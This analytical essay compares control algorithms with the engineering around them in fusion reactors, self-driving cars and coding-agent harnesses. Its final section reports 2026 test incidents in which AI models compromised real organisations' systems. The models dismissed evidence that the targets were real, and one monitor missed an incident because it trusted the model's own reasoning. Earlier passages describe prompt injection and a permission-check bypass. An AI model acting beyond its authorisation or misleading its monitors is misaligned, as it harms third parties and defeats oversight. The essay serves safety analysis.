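reward = |previous error| - |current error|
```

Training took 100,000 steps, or about 10 seconds of simulated operation if each step lasted one control interval. The simulator is much more elaborate than the reward. It reconstructs real runs, updates its equations every 10 milliseconds, and includes voltage limits, sensor noise and a measurement delay. In one run, the real plasma had only oscillated, but the simulated plasma tended to escape control before the researchers corrected the simulator's position signal and added noise.

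They then tested the controllers in simulation on a run that they had not used for training:

| Controller | Time to settle | Accumulated error | Typical voltage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 36 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24 V |
| Learned, with an added integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30 V |

The learned controller settled quickly and used little voltage, but it left a small lasting error. Xing and colleagues corrected this with an integral term, as PID controllers do, and the accumulated error fell by 78%. This measure gives more weight to errors late in the run.

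On the real machine, the learned controller regulated the plasma in more than ten runs. It was active only during a preset window, such as 200 milliseconds, and the usual control system handled the rest. In seven runs the researchers chose as representative, the average error was typically 1–5 millimeters, about as good as PID, and the controller used less actuator effort.

Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, note that most learned controllers for tokamaks had been stand-alone demonstrations. They built PACMAN, a common framework for the American tokamak DIII-D. It checks the inputs, runs the learned models, resolves conflicts and limits the final commands. The controller sends no command if an essential measurement is missing or faulty, and PACMAN sends none if two controllers disagree about the same actuator. Rothstein and colleagues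 acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest adding a planned shutdown of the plasma as an alternative.

One of PACMAN's reinforcement-learning controllers takes 0.8 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, or under 2% of the computing time, but this doesn't measure its share of the engineering effort. Nine experiments have used the framework, so a team adding a tenth could reuse most of the supporting code. The control algorithm might then make up a large share of that team's work, even though the controller would depend on as much supporting engineering as the others.

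### Acceptance tests for a learned control law

Engineers on these projects chose the learned rule's goal, inputs, limits and training conditions, then tested the result, but they did not have to write the rule. This makes the control-law share harder to define. The narrow definition includes fitting a model for model predictive control, so it should also include training a network. Cleaning old sensor records for training would then count as control-law work, while running the same checks on live readings would count as supporting engineering.

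Testing also matters more for a learned control rule because engineers can learn little from reading it. An engineer can interpret the three settings of a PID controller, but each BCOOLER network has roughly 800,000 adjustable numbers, judging by the layer sizes in the paper.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that learned controllers remain rare in real process plants because of strict safety and stability requirements. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), such plants must typically stay within every limit at every step, during training as well as use, and standard methods do not guarantee this. BCOOLER experimented on live equipment and could slightly exceed some measurement limits, which might be acceptable for an office's cooling water but not for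 a chemical reactor.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes the slow adoption of trained controllers to a lack of clear criteria for when one is ready. It proposes a statistical test that the operator can use to decide whether to deploy the controller, hold off or reject it, with PID or model predictive control as the fallback.

A short series of successes is weak evidence for such a decision. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 - p)^n. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

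Even 299 successes are evidence only about conditions like those in the test. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly notes that the range of plasma conditions simulated in training sets the limits within which the controller should be reliable. Engineers therefore have to choose that range and keep the machine within it.

Learning can also help without controlling the machine directly. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), researchers used it before the run began to plan how to shut down a tokamak's plasma. They considered this easier to apply on safety-critical machines than real-time learned control. Engineers also have time to check the plan before the machine follows it.

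## Self-driving cars: from separate modules to learned driving

A self-driving car has to cope with whatever other people do on the road, whereas the operators of a tokamak or a chiller plant largely decide what conditions their controller will face. Much of the early engineering for these cars came from three races run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2004, the best robot covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five robots finished a desert course in 2005, and six completed the 2007 Urban Challenge among moving cars at a closed air base.

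### The modules of the DARPA vehicles

The leading teams divided driving into similar functions. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, localization works out where the car is, and prediction estimates where other vehicles are going. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and vehicle control turns them into movements of the steering wheel, throttle and brake.

*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes how these functions fitted together in Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won in 2007. Boss had 17 sensors and ran 60 processes. When another car approached, software written for each type of sensor discarded false echoes. A second layer combined the remaining readings into a moving rectangle and predicted its position over the next few seconds, either by extending its motion or by assuming it would follow the road. The planner then generated several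 paths, some slightly to the left or right of the lane's center, and chose the best one that avoided a collision.

Following the chosen path takes much less code. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, give the basic law that steered Stanford's winning car in 2005:

```
steering angle = heading error + arctan(k * distance off path / speed)
```

The heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the path's. With k set to 1 per second, a car that is 1 meter off its path turns its wheels an extra 5.7 degrees toward the path at 10 meters per second, and 2.9 degrees at 20 meters per second. In a simplified model of the car, this law provably returns the car to its path, and a small offset shrinks by about 63% every second. The model ignores delays, steering-column inertia and tire slip, so the team added damping and a correction for slip.

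Stanley's speed controller used proportional-integral control, like cruise control. Its target was the lowest of three speeds: one from the path planner, one from a module that responded to steep or rough ground, and one from a module that checked for faults such as lost GPS signals.

Steering and speed control were two of about 30 modules in Stanley, or about 7%, though modules can differ greatly in size. The path planner could also count as part of the control law. An operator usually supplies the setpoint for a factory loop, but Stanley's planner computed a new path ten times a second. Choosing a good path was also harder than following it.

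*A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2008) reports about 140,000 lines of code for Talos, MIT's car in the 2007 race, including tools for recording, replaying and displaying data. It lists ten main subsystems, one of which handled steering and speed. The team deliberately kept that subsystem simple, with no adaptation or switching between modes, because a failure there would have been critical and the planner had to predict how the car would respond.

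Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) describes Ody-Era, a car that ran on a far smaller program of 4,000 lines of Visual Basic and cost its builders less than $20,000. It passed several qualifying rounds but was eliminated well before the finals, whereas Talos finished fourth. Make contrasts Ody-Era with rivals that had hundreds of thousands of lines in their "control algorithms," a phrase that must include perception and planning as well as steering.

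None of these accounts reports how the engineers' hours were divided among the functions. Stanford's team had four groups: vehicle, software, testing, and press and fundraising. The testers belonged to no other group, but testing's share of the work can't be determined without knowing the size of each group.

### From a race to a service

Stanford measured progress mainly by the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to intervene. It rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no failures. During the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time. Incorrect time stamps on the readings made the software place obstacles where there were none, and in four cases the car swerved significantly. The fault was in the timing of the data, so a better steering law would not have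 helped.

Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometers by itself in 16 months of development. Urmson's *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* describes 65 days of full-system tests using a playbook of more than 250 driving events. During one endurance run, a 2-millimeter gash in a signal wire cut all the car's electrical power. On the morning of the final, Boss lost its GPS signal, apparently because a giant television screen near the start was jamming it, and the organizers had to switch the screen off.

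The team also wrote an elaborate recovery system for when the planner found no path. On an ordinary road, it tried goals farther ahead, then one behind the car, and eventually a U-turn. A separate rule chose a random nearby goal if the car had not moved a meter in five minutes. Urmson considers this robustness a key element of the win. The recovery system also compensated for a bug during the final, when the planner failed to register that the car in front had driven away. Boss waited, then turned around and took another route that added 2.7 kilometers.

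That detour took a few minutes in a race, but a taxi that stopped in the same way could block a junction. The final also had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the organizers could pause every car when something went wrong. Each team needed its car to work on one day, and nobody had to maintain it or update its maps afterward. Urmson called the verification and validation of urban driving "an unsolved problem" and warned that teams could easily build cars that passed scripted tests but could not handle a varied world. By the 95% standard used earlier for learned controllers, Stanley's 418 miles without a failure rule out only failures more frequent than about one every 140 miles.

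### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had interpreted the woman:

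| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
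| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the prediction software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. According to the NTSB, the design also made no allowance for jaywalking. But Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they encountered them routinely.

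The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they had programmed a one-second delay to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was supposed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

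A rough calculation from the recorded speeds helps separate these faults. The car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 meters to stop and needed about 42 meters within the same limits. The poor prediction therefore delayed recognition of the emergency until fairly ordinary braking could no longer stop the car in time.

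Several protections outside Uber's software could still have helped. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its own system was driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

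Uber recorded video of its operators but seldom reviewed it unless somebody reported a violation. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

The car's system reported no sensor or computer failures during the trip, and the software handled the emergency as its designers had intended. The emergency logic could therefore have passed verification, but validation should have shown that the specification did not suit a street where people jaywalk. An investigator counting defects could assign this crash to prediction, the braking rules, the operator or the staffing decision. The braking rules would count as control-law work under a broad definition, but the steering and speed controllers seem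 to have worked correctly.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and allow for jaywalking, and removed the braking delay. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, after its engineers had stopped the two sets of radars from interfering with each other. Each car again carried two people, and a camera checked whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The engineers already knew about this case, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle cases they had not seen.

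### Tesla's 300,000 lines

Uber's engineers had chosen by hand what the perception software passed to the prediction software, and the woman's earlier positions were lost between the two. An end-to-end system avoids such handovers by using a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving actions. The network learns mainly from recordings of human driving, which can teach it things that are hard to write as rules, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a similar argument from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work.

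Tesla's Full Self-Driving software switched to this approach in version 12. The car site InsideEVs quotes Elon Musk as saying that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that." Tesla made a narrower claim in its release note, which, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD v12 becomes Beta, Tesla releases version 12.1 to employees* (2023), said that a single network had replaced over 300,000 lines in the "city-streets driving stack." According to ArenaEV, Tesla published this one sentence instead of its usual technical notes.

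The claim therefore covers code that drove the car on city streets. It gives no figure for the code that remained for highways, for the cameras and brakes, or for checking that the driver was paying attention. It also leaves out the programs that Tesla uses to collect data, train the network and test it, most of which never run in a customer's car. Tesla did not publish the total amount of code before or after the change, so the 300,000 lines cannot be converted into a percentage.

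Even with these limits, the change is strong evidence against a fixed ratio between control laws and supporting engineering. Suppose a car has 300,000 lines of driving rules and 700,000 lines of other code, so the rules are 30% of the code. If engineers replace the rules with a network that needs only 3,000 lines to run, control's share of the code falls to 0.4%, even though the car's job is the same and the network makes at least as many of the decisions as the rules did. Control's share of engineering hours might rise, because training the network could count as control-law work.

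### Data and simulation in place of rules

Replacing a rule with learned behavior can shift work from writing code to finding training data, as stop signs show. Once the perception software has found the sign, a programmer can write "stop completely at the line" in a few lines of code. A network that imitates people will learn to roll through, because only 0.5% of drivers in Tesla's data came to a full stop. At that rate, engineers would have to search about 200,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs to find 1,000 full stops. Musk said that Tesla trained the network specifically to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. During the demonstration that InsideEVs describes, the car still slowed at one sign without stopping.

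Another weakness of imitation is that recordings contain few examples of a car recovering after it has drifted, because people usually keep their cars near the middle of the lane. A network that makes a small steering error can enter a situation it has rarely seen, make a larger error there, and drift further.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by training their network in a simulator built from real driving data. The simulator responds to the network's own steering, including its mistakes, so the network can practice recovering from them. The network learned to drive without hand-written driving rules. However, the researchers first had to build a simulator realistic enough to learn from, and any error in it could teach the network something false about the road. Xing and colleagues had the same difficulty with their simulated plasma.

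Newer training methods add further steps. Engineers search driving logs for rare dangerous events, use a learned model to generate variations of them, and retrain the network on the results. They then test the retrained network in simulation and on real roads. One near miss with a pedestrian can become many training cases, but someone has to check that the generated pedestrians behave plausibly.

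Testing may now be the harder part. Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Tesla, summarized a talk in which Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest challenge, because a network can do well on recorded data and still fail on the road. Tesla has built a learned simulator that generates the views from eight cameras. Engineers can use it to insert a pedestrian or to test a new version of the network on an earlier failure. This account is secondhand, but it fits what Urmson wrote about validation in 2008.

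Correcting a learned driver also takes different work. An engineer who finds a mistake in a written rule can change the rule and test the code that uses it. With a network, the engineer changes the training data or the reward, retrains the network, and checks that its driving has not become worse in other situations. Tesla has therefore removed a large amount of hand-written driving code and taken on more work in data, simulation and validation. Neither Tesla nor Goff and colleagues report how many hours the work took before and after such a change, so it is unclear whether the total went up or down.

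### Waymo's approach and the safety results

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, uses cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed maps. The sixth generation of its system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The previous generation had 29, five and six. Waymo also relies heavily on learning. In late 2025 it said that a single large model underlies its driving software, its simulator and a program that critiques the driving, and that each path gets a separate check before the car follows it. Waymo and Tesla therefore differ less in whether they use learning than in how much they add to it in sensors, maps and checks.

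Extra sensors can compensate for one another's weaknesses in glare, darkness or rain, but they also add work. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its software still predicted the woman's path incorrectly. Stanford left its radar out of the 2005 race after its driver software repeatedly caused trouble and sometimes stalled the computer. Tesla uses only cameras, which avoids the work of calibrating and reconciling different kinds of sensors but gives up the independent measurement of distance that lidar or radar would provide.

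Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff while continuing to drive themselves. Urmson suggested something similar after the Urban Challenge. He estimated that Boss might have requested help three times in four hours and finished about 15 minutes sooner. With that help, much of the complicated recovery code would have been unnecessary. Remote help replaces some of that code with people, who must be available when the cars need them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at about the same time. The responses came late, some cars held up traffic, and Waymo suspended service.

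Before it deploys its cars, Waymo assembles a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument covers the equipment, the driving and how the company runs the service. Uber's 2018 test program had no formal safety plan.

In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. It had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Insurance claims are a useful check because Waymo does not decide who files them, although its researchers took part in the study. The results apply to the cities and roads where Waymo had chosen to operate, and they cannot show how much of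 the improvement came from the sensors, the learned driving, the maps or the remote staff.

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. According to the listing for *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk by Elluswamy, he said in early 2026 that the service was running without safety drivers and used only cameras to see the road. This is evidence of Tesla's confidence in the system, but it does not give a crash rate. Tesla's figures for customers who supervise their own cars do not give a driverless crash rate either, because they measure the software and a human driver together. A fair comparison with Waymo would need driverless miles from both companies on similar roads, with the same definition of a crash.

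## The software around language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Tesla's network can only drive, but one language model can write a program, plan a trip or summarize a contract. The model produces only text, so a harness turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model.

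In 2024 a research system called SWE-Agent gave models tools designed for viewing and editing files. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all offered coding agents, and engineers had begun to call building the software around a model "harness engineering."

### One task, step by step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is unusually well documented because the company accidentally published its source code in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced a user's request to fix a failing test through the code.

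The harness first gathers the request, the conversation so far, any standing instructions and a list of available tools. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness shortens this material if necessary. It then sends the text to the model, which replies with a request to run the test. The harness checks whether it may run that command. If so, a tool runs the test, and the harness adds the output to the conversation.

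The model now has the error message. It may ask to open a file, change a line and run the test again, and each request goes through the same steps. The task normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In outline, the program is:

```
repeat:
    text = instructions + tool list + conversation, shortened to fit
    reply = model(text)
    if reply requests no tool: stop
    for each requested action:
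        if permitted(action): result = run(action)
        else: result = reason for refusal
        add action and result to the conversation
```

This is a feedback loop, and most of its parts have a counterpart in an ordinary control system:

| Control system | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | The user's request |
| Sensors | Tools that read files, web pages and test results |
| Control law | The trained model and its instructions |
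| Actuators | Tools that edit files and run commands |
| Plant | The files, programs and accounts that the tools can reach |
| Limits | Caps on steps, cost and length of text |
| Interlocks | Permission rules |
| Fault handling | Retries and a backup model |
| Operator modes | Settings from "approve every plan" to "skip most prompts" |

Feedback lets an agent succeed even though its model makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues quote a calculation by the writer Chip Huyen that an agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal. A coding agent that makes a bad edit can see the test fail and try again, much as cruise control corrects for a hill without knowing about it in advance. But the agent can only correct mistakes that show up in something it reads, and a test may not cover the part of the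 program that the edit broke.

### Where the comparison is poor

A thermometer supplies readings automatically, but an agent usually has to choose what to read, so it can miss a problem by never opening the right file. What the agent reads can also change its goal, whereas a faulty thermometer may give a controller the wrong temperature but cannot change what the controller is meant to do. For example, a web page can contain instructions that the model treats as the user's. Attackers exploit this in what engineers call prompt injection.

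The agent's memory of earlier steps is also less dependable than a state estimate. Claude Code shortens a long conversation in up to five stages. It starts by replacing very long tool outputs with references to them, and as a last resort asks the model to write a summary. A Kalman filter also condenses past measurements, but unlike the summary, it calculates how uncertain its estimate is. Liu and colleagues note that users cannot easily see what the summary left out.

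Actuators differ even more. A throttle moves only between closed and fully open, so one line of code can keep its command within limits. A shell command can copy a file, erase a disk or start another program that does either, so the permission code has to determine what a command would do before deciding whether to allow it.

Claude Code does some of this by splitting a compound command into parts and checking each against a list of forbidden actions. Security researchers found that it skipped these checks for commands with more than 50 parts and showed the user a single general approval prompt instead. Checking every part of the longest commands had made the interface freeze. Like the optimization in model predictive control, the interlock had to finish within a time limit.

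Interlocks on a machine usually depend on a few conditions that are true or false, and engineers can test every combination. Several of Claude Code's seven layers of protection work this way. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, for example, and a sandbox can restrict which files and network connections a command can reach. Another layer is a second model that judges whether an action looks safe. Engineers can test that model on examples, but they cannot list every action it might have to judge.

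The user is another safeguard, though perhaps a weak one. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts they see, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that people approve out of habit. The figure alone does not show this, since a careful user would approve 95% of requests if 5% were unsafe. A more informative figure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse. Use of automatic approval also rises with experience, from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions, but this could reflect either carelessness or justified trust. Sandboxing reduces the reliance on user approval by letting the agent act freely where it can do little damage. Anthropic estimates that it cut prompts by 84%.

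Jitter matters less to a coding agent than to a disk drive, because a file usually stays the same while the model computes its next step, but the order of events can still matter. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found two flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings and extensions run code before the user could decide whether to trust the project. Even correct permission rules could offer no protection, because they were not yet active. Anthropic fixed both flaws within weeks.

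Control engineers can write equations for a tank or a car and use them to prove that a control loop will settle. Nobody has comparable equations for how a large program responds to an edit, or for what a language model will do with an unfamiliar error message, so engineers who build agents have to rely on tests and on limits set outside the model.

### Eleven coding agents

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. The sample included Claude Code and its counterparts from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, along with seven open-source systems. Together with a program that coordinates other agents, the code came to roughly four million lines. The researchers divided every harness into seven subsystems and recorded the simplest and most elaborate version of each:

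| Subsystem | Simplest version | An elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | A plain loop | A permanent log of events, with actions running in parallel |
| Connection to the model | One library call and one template | Support for many model providers |
| Tools | The shell | 43 separate tools |
| Memory and context | The full conversation, never shortened | Notes that the agent maintains across sessions |
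| Safety and permissions | Limits on cost and number of steps | Rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox |
| Orchestration | None | Agents that start and direct other agents |
| Extensibility | A way to substitute pieces of code | Plugins from a marketplace |

These subsystems do not divide neatly into control law and supporting engineering. The agent loop looks most like core logic, but it also determines when to stop and how to recover from failures. Orchestration can help choose the next action or just pass messages. Measuring the control law's share therefore requires classifying each function, not just counting the lines in each subsystem.

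Most of the simplest versions of this software come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines of code. It has a loop, one template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits. Its developers report that it scores in the same range as systems about a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems from GitHub.

Barbaste and colleagues caution that the developers reported their own scores, using different models at different times. If the small harness ran with a newer model than a large one did, and both solved 70% of the problems, the newer model could have made up for a worse harness. A fair comparison would run the same model in both harnesses on the same problems, with the same budget.

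The 100 lines also depend on a lot of outside code. The LiteLLM library handles communication with the model's provider, and the shell gives the agent access to every program installed on the computer. As with the copied drivers in the warehouse cart, the line count depends on whether borrowed code is included.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, the larger systems differ from the smallest mainly in safety, recovery, cost management and extensibility, rather than in whether they complete the task. This is plausible because a benchmark of software repairs does not measure whether an agent asks before deleting a file or resumes after a lost connection. Similarly, the five-line PID program would pass any test in which the valve never reached its limit.

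A better harness can still improve task performance. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and others in which a program revised a harness, starting from one about as simple as Mini-SWE-Agent. With the final version, the agent solved 71.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the harness's advantages carried over to other model families. When the experimenters tested the components separately, the gains came from tools, long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools. Changing the model's general instructions alone did not help.

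The two results are compatible, because strong models seem able to do much of the work with almost no harness, and better tools and memory raise the success rate further. Neither benchmark measures the harm an agent does while completing a task, so neither result shows how much engineering is needed before an agent can work unattended on important files.

### The 1.6% estimate

According to a widely repeated figure, 1.6% of Claude Code is AI decision logic and the other 98.4% is the software around it. The figure comes from *Dive into Claude Code*, which attributes it to "community analysis" but does not name the analysis or explain how the lines were counted.

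Liu and colleagues sort their evidence into three groups: Anthropic's own publications, claims they checked in the code, and claims they reconstructed from community analysis or inference. The 1.6% figure belongs to the third group. They checked many of the paper's other claims against specific files and functions, so their description of the loop and the permission system is better supported than this figure.

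People hedged the number less as they repeated it. In *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, Greyling calls it one community estimate in the text but states it as fact in the title. The project's own web page for *Dive into Claude Code* says "only 1.6%" without calling it an estimate.

The total line count is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues count about 512,000 lines in version 2.1.88, but *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives 163,318 for the same version. If decision logic makes up 1.6% of the code, it comes to about 8,200 lines by the first count or 2,600 by the second.

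Neither number matches the size of the file that contains the agent loop, which is the obvious candidate. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) puts that file at 1,729 lines, or 0.3% of the larger total and 1.1% of the smaller. The estimate must therefore include something else, perhaps the safety classifier or the instructions sent to the model. The loop file is also a poor measure of decision logic, because it contains the code for shortening conversations and recovering from errors. Under the narrow definition of a control law, little in the file besides the call to the model counts as the decision.

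The main objection is that the count leaves out the model. The leaked code was the harness. The trained network, which chooses which files to read, what edits to make and when to stop, runs elsewhere and has no lines of code to count. *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent* points out that the 1.6% measures lines of code, not value, since the same harness would fail with a weaker model. The article does not test this, but Mini-SWE-Agent's results are consistent with most of the skill being in the model.

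Tesla's 300,000 lines raised the same problem of deciding what to count, as did Sculley's figure of at most 5% learning code, which depended on whether the learning package was included. The problem is worse with language models because one network serves many products. Training a model takes enormous effort, but Anthropic also uses its models outside Claude Code, so attributing all of that effort to Claude Code would be as misleading as attributing none of it.

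The percentage also depends on how the agent is designed. Some agents follow a graph in which engineers have written out the possible steps and the conditions for moving between them, whereas Claude Code leaves those choices to the model. A graph-based agent would have more decision logic in its code, even if it used the same model and did the same work. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret the low percentage as a sign that Anthropic chose to invest in infrastructure rather than hand-written planning. Their interpretation compares two kinds of harness code, so it does not show that harnesses matter more than models.

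Even small changes in where engineers put instructions could affect the measured share of decision logic. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight agents three months apart and found that rules for the agents' behavior were moving from the written instructions to configuration settings. A count that treated the instructions as decision logic and the settings as infrastructure would show a falling share of decision logic, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

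The broader claim that most of Claude Code's source lies outside the loop holds without the 1.6% figure, because the loop file is about 1% of the code even with the smaller total. The rest includes permissions, tools, the display, stored sessions and connections to other software, most of which fits the definition of supporting engineering. The number of working hours each part took is unknown, and Anthropic's engineers may have written much of the code with Claude Code.

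### Misread images and inconsistent answers

An agent that works in a browser or on a desktop often has to read the screen from an image. If it misreads a button or a number, it can carry out a sensible plan based on wrong information. Further reasoning may not help, because the error, like aliasing, enters with the measurement. Engineers can instead improve the measurement, for example by giving the agent the text of a web page in place of a screenshot, or by having a separate program check that the right box is ticked. Either would be supporting engineering that compensates for a weakness in the model.

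Such errors are easy to overcount. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that many apparent perception errors in a pilot came from unclear questions. Its developers rewrote these questions until independent annotators agreed on what they meant. Ordinary people then answered each question in the wording that the models would see, and the developers revised or removed any that people answered inconsistently or too slowly. Finally, they kept the test hard for the models under evaluation, so a model would probably make fewer errors on everyday images than its score suggests.

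A model can also be right on one try and wrong on the next. Liu and colleagues point to tau-bench, a benchmark that measures the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several independent trials, which can be much lower than its chance of succeeding once. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. In practice, errors are seldom independent, because a model may always fail on one kind of picture and never on another. The harness can reduce random errors by asking several times and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help if the model always misreads the same picture, just as adding identical flight computers doesn't protect against a programming error they all share.

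For an agent that works unattended, succeeding every time matters more than succeeding once. A person who asks an agent to pay 100 bills needs each one paid correctly the first time, not just on one of several attempts. Many teams may not measure this consistency. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,340 people by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Nearly 89% had tools for observing what their agents did, but only 52.4% tested them offline, on prepared cases.

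Companies have published little evidence of this kind about their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries, and they found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four agents. The index covers only what companies disclose, and some may test more than they publish. Still, people outside the company cannot tell from a test of the model alone whether the permission rules work or whether the agent uses its tools safely.

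### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by giving them a practice target to break into. On July 30, 2026, it reported that models had instead gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was mistakenly connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

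Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, which suggested that they had believed their instructions. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now faulted the models' judgment because they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

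Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers reran parts of the incident with hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realized the systems were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from the same point. Claude Mythos 5's behavior was the most worrying. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

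Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests properly. Better judgment could also have prevented them. Someone counting defects in July would probably have assigned all of them to configuration, which is supporting engineering, while someone counting in September could have assigned them to the model. Investigators of the Uber crash faced the same choice.

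Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards against hacking that it ships with its products, because they would have interfered with the test. Uber had likewise turned off the Volvo's emergency braking while its own software drove. Removing one layer of protection may be reasonable, but safety then depends more on the remaining layers, and in Anthropic's test the network isolation was missing too.

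Isolation would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers intentionally gave it access. Many useful agents need such access. Anthropic considers similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack a computer.

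The investigation also tested the monitors meant to catch such behavior. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught it reliably. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the systems as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

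This monitor was separate software, but it got its information about the situation from the model it was checking, like a spacecraft monitor that uses the same wrong data as the controller. A record of network traffic would have given it independent information. Anthropic also tested the monitors on incidents it already understood, so their successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

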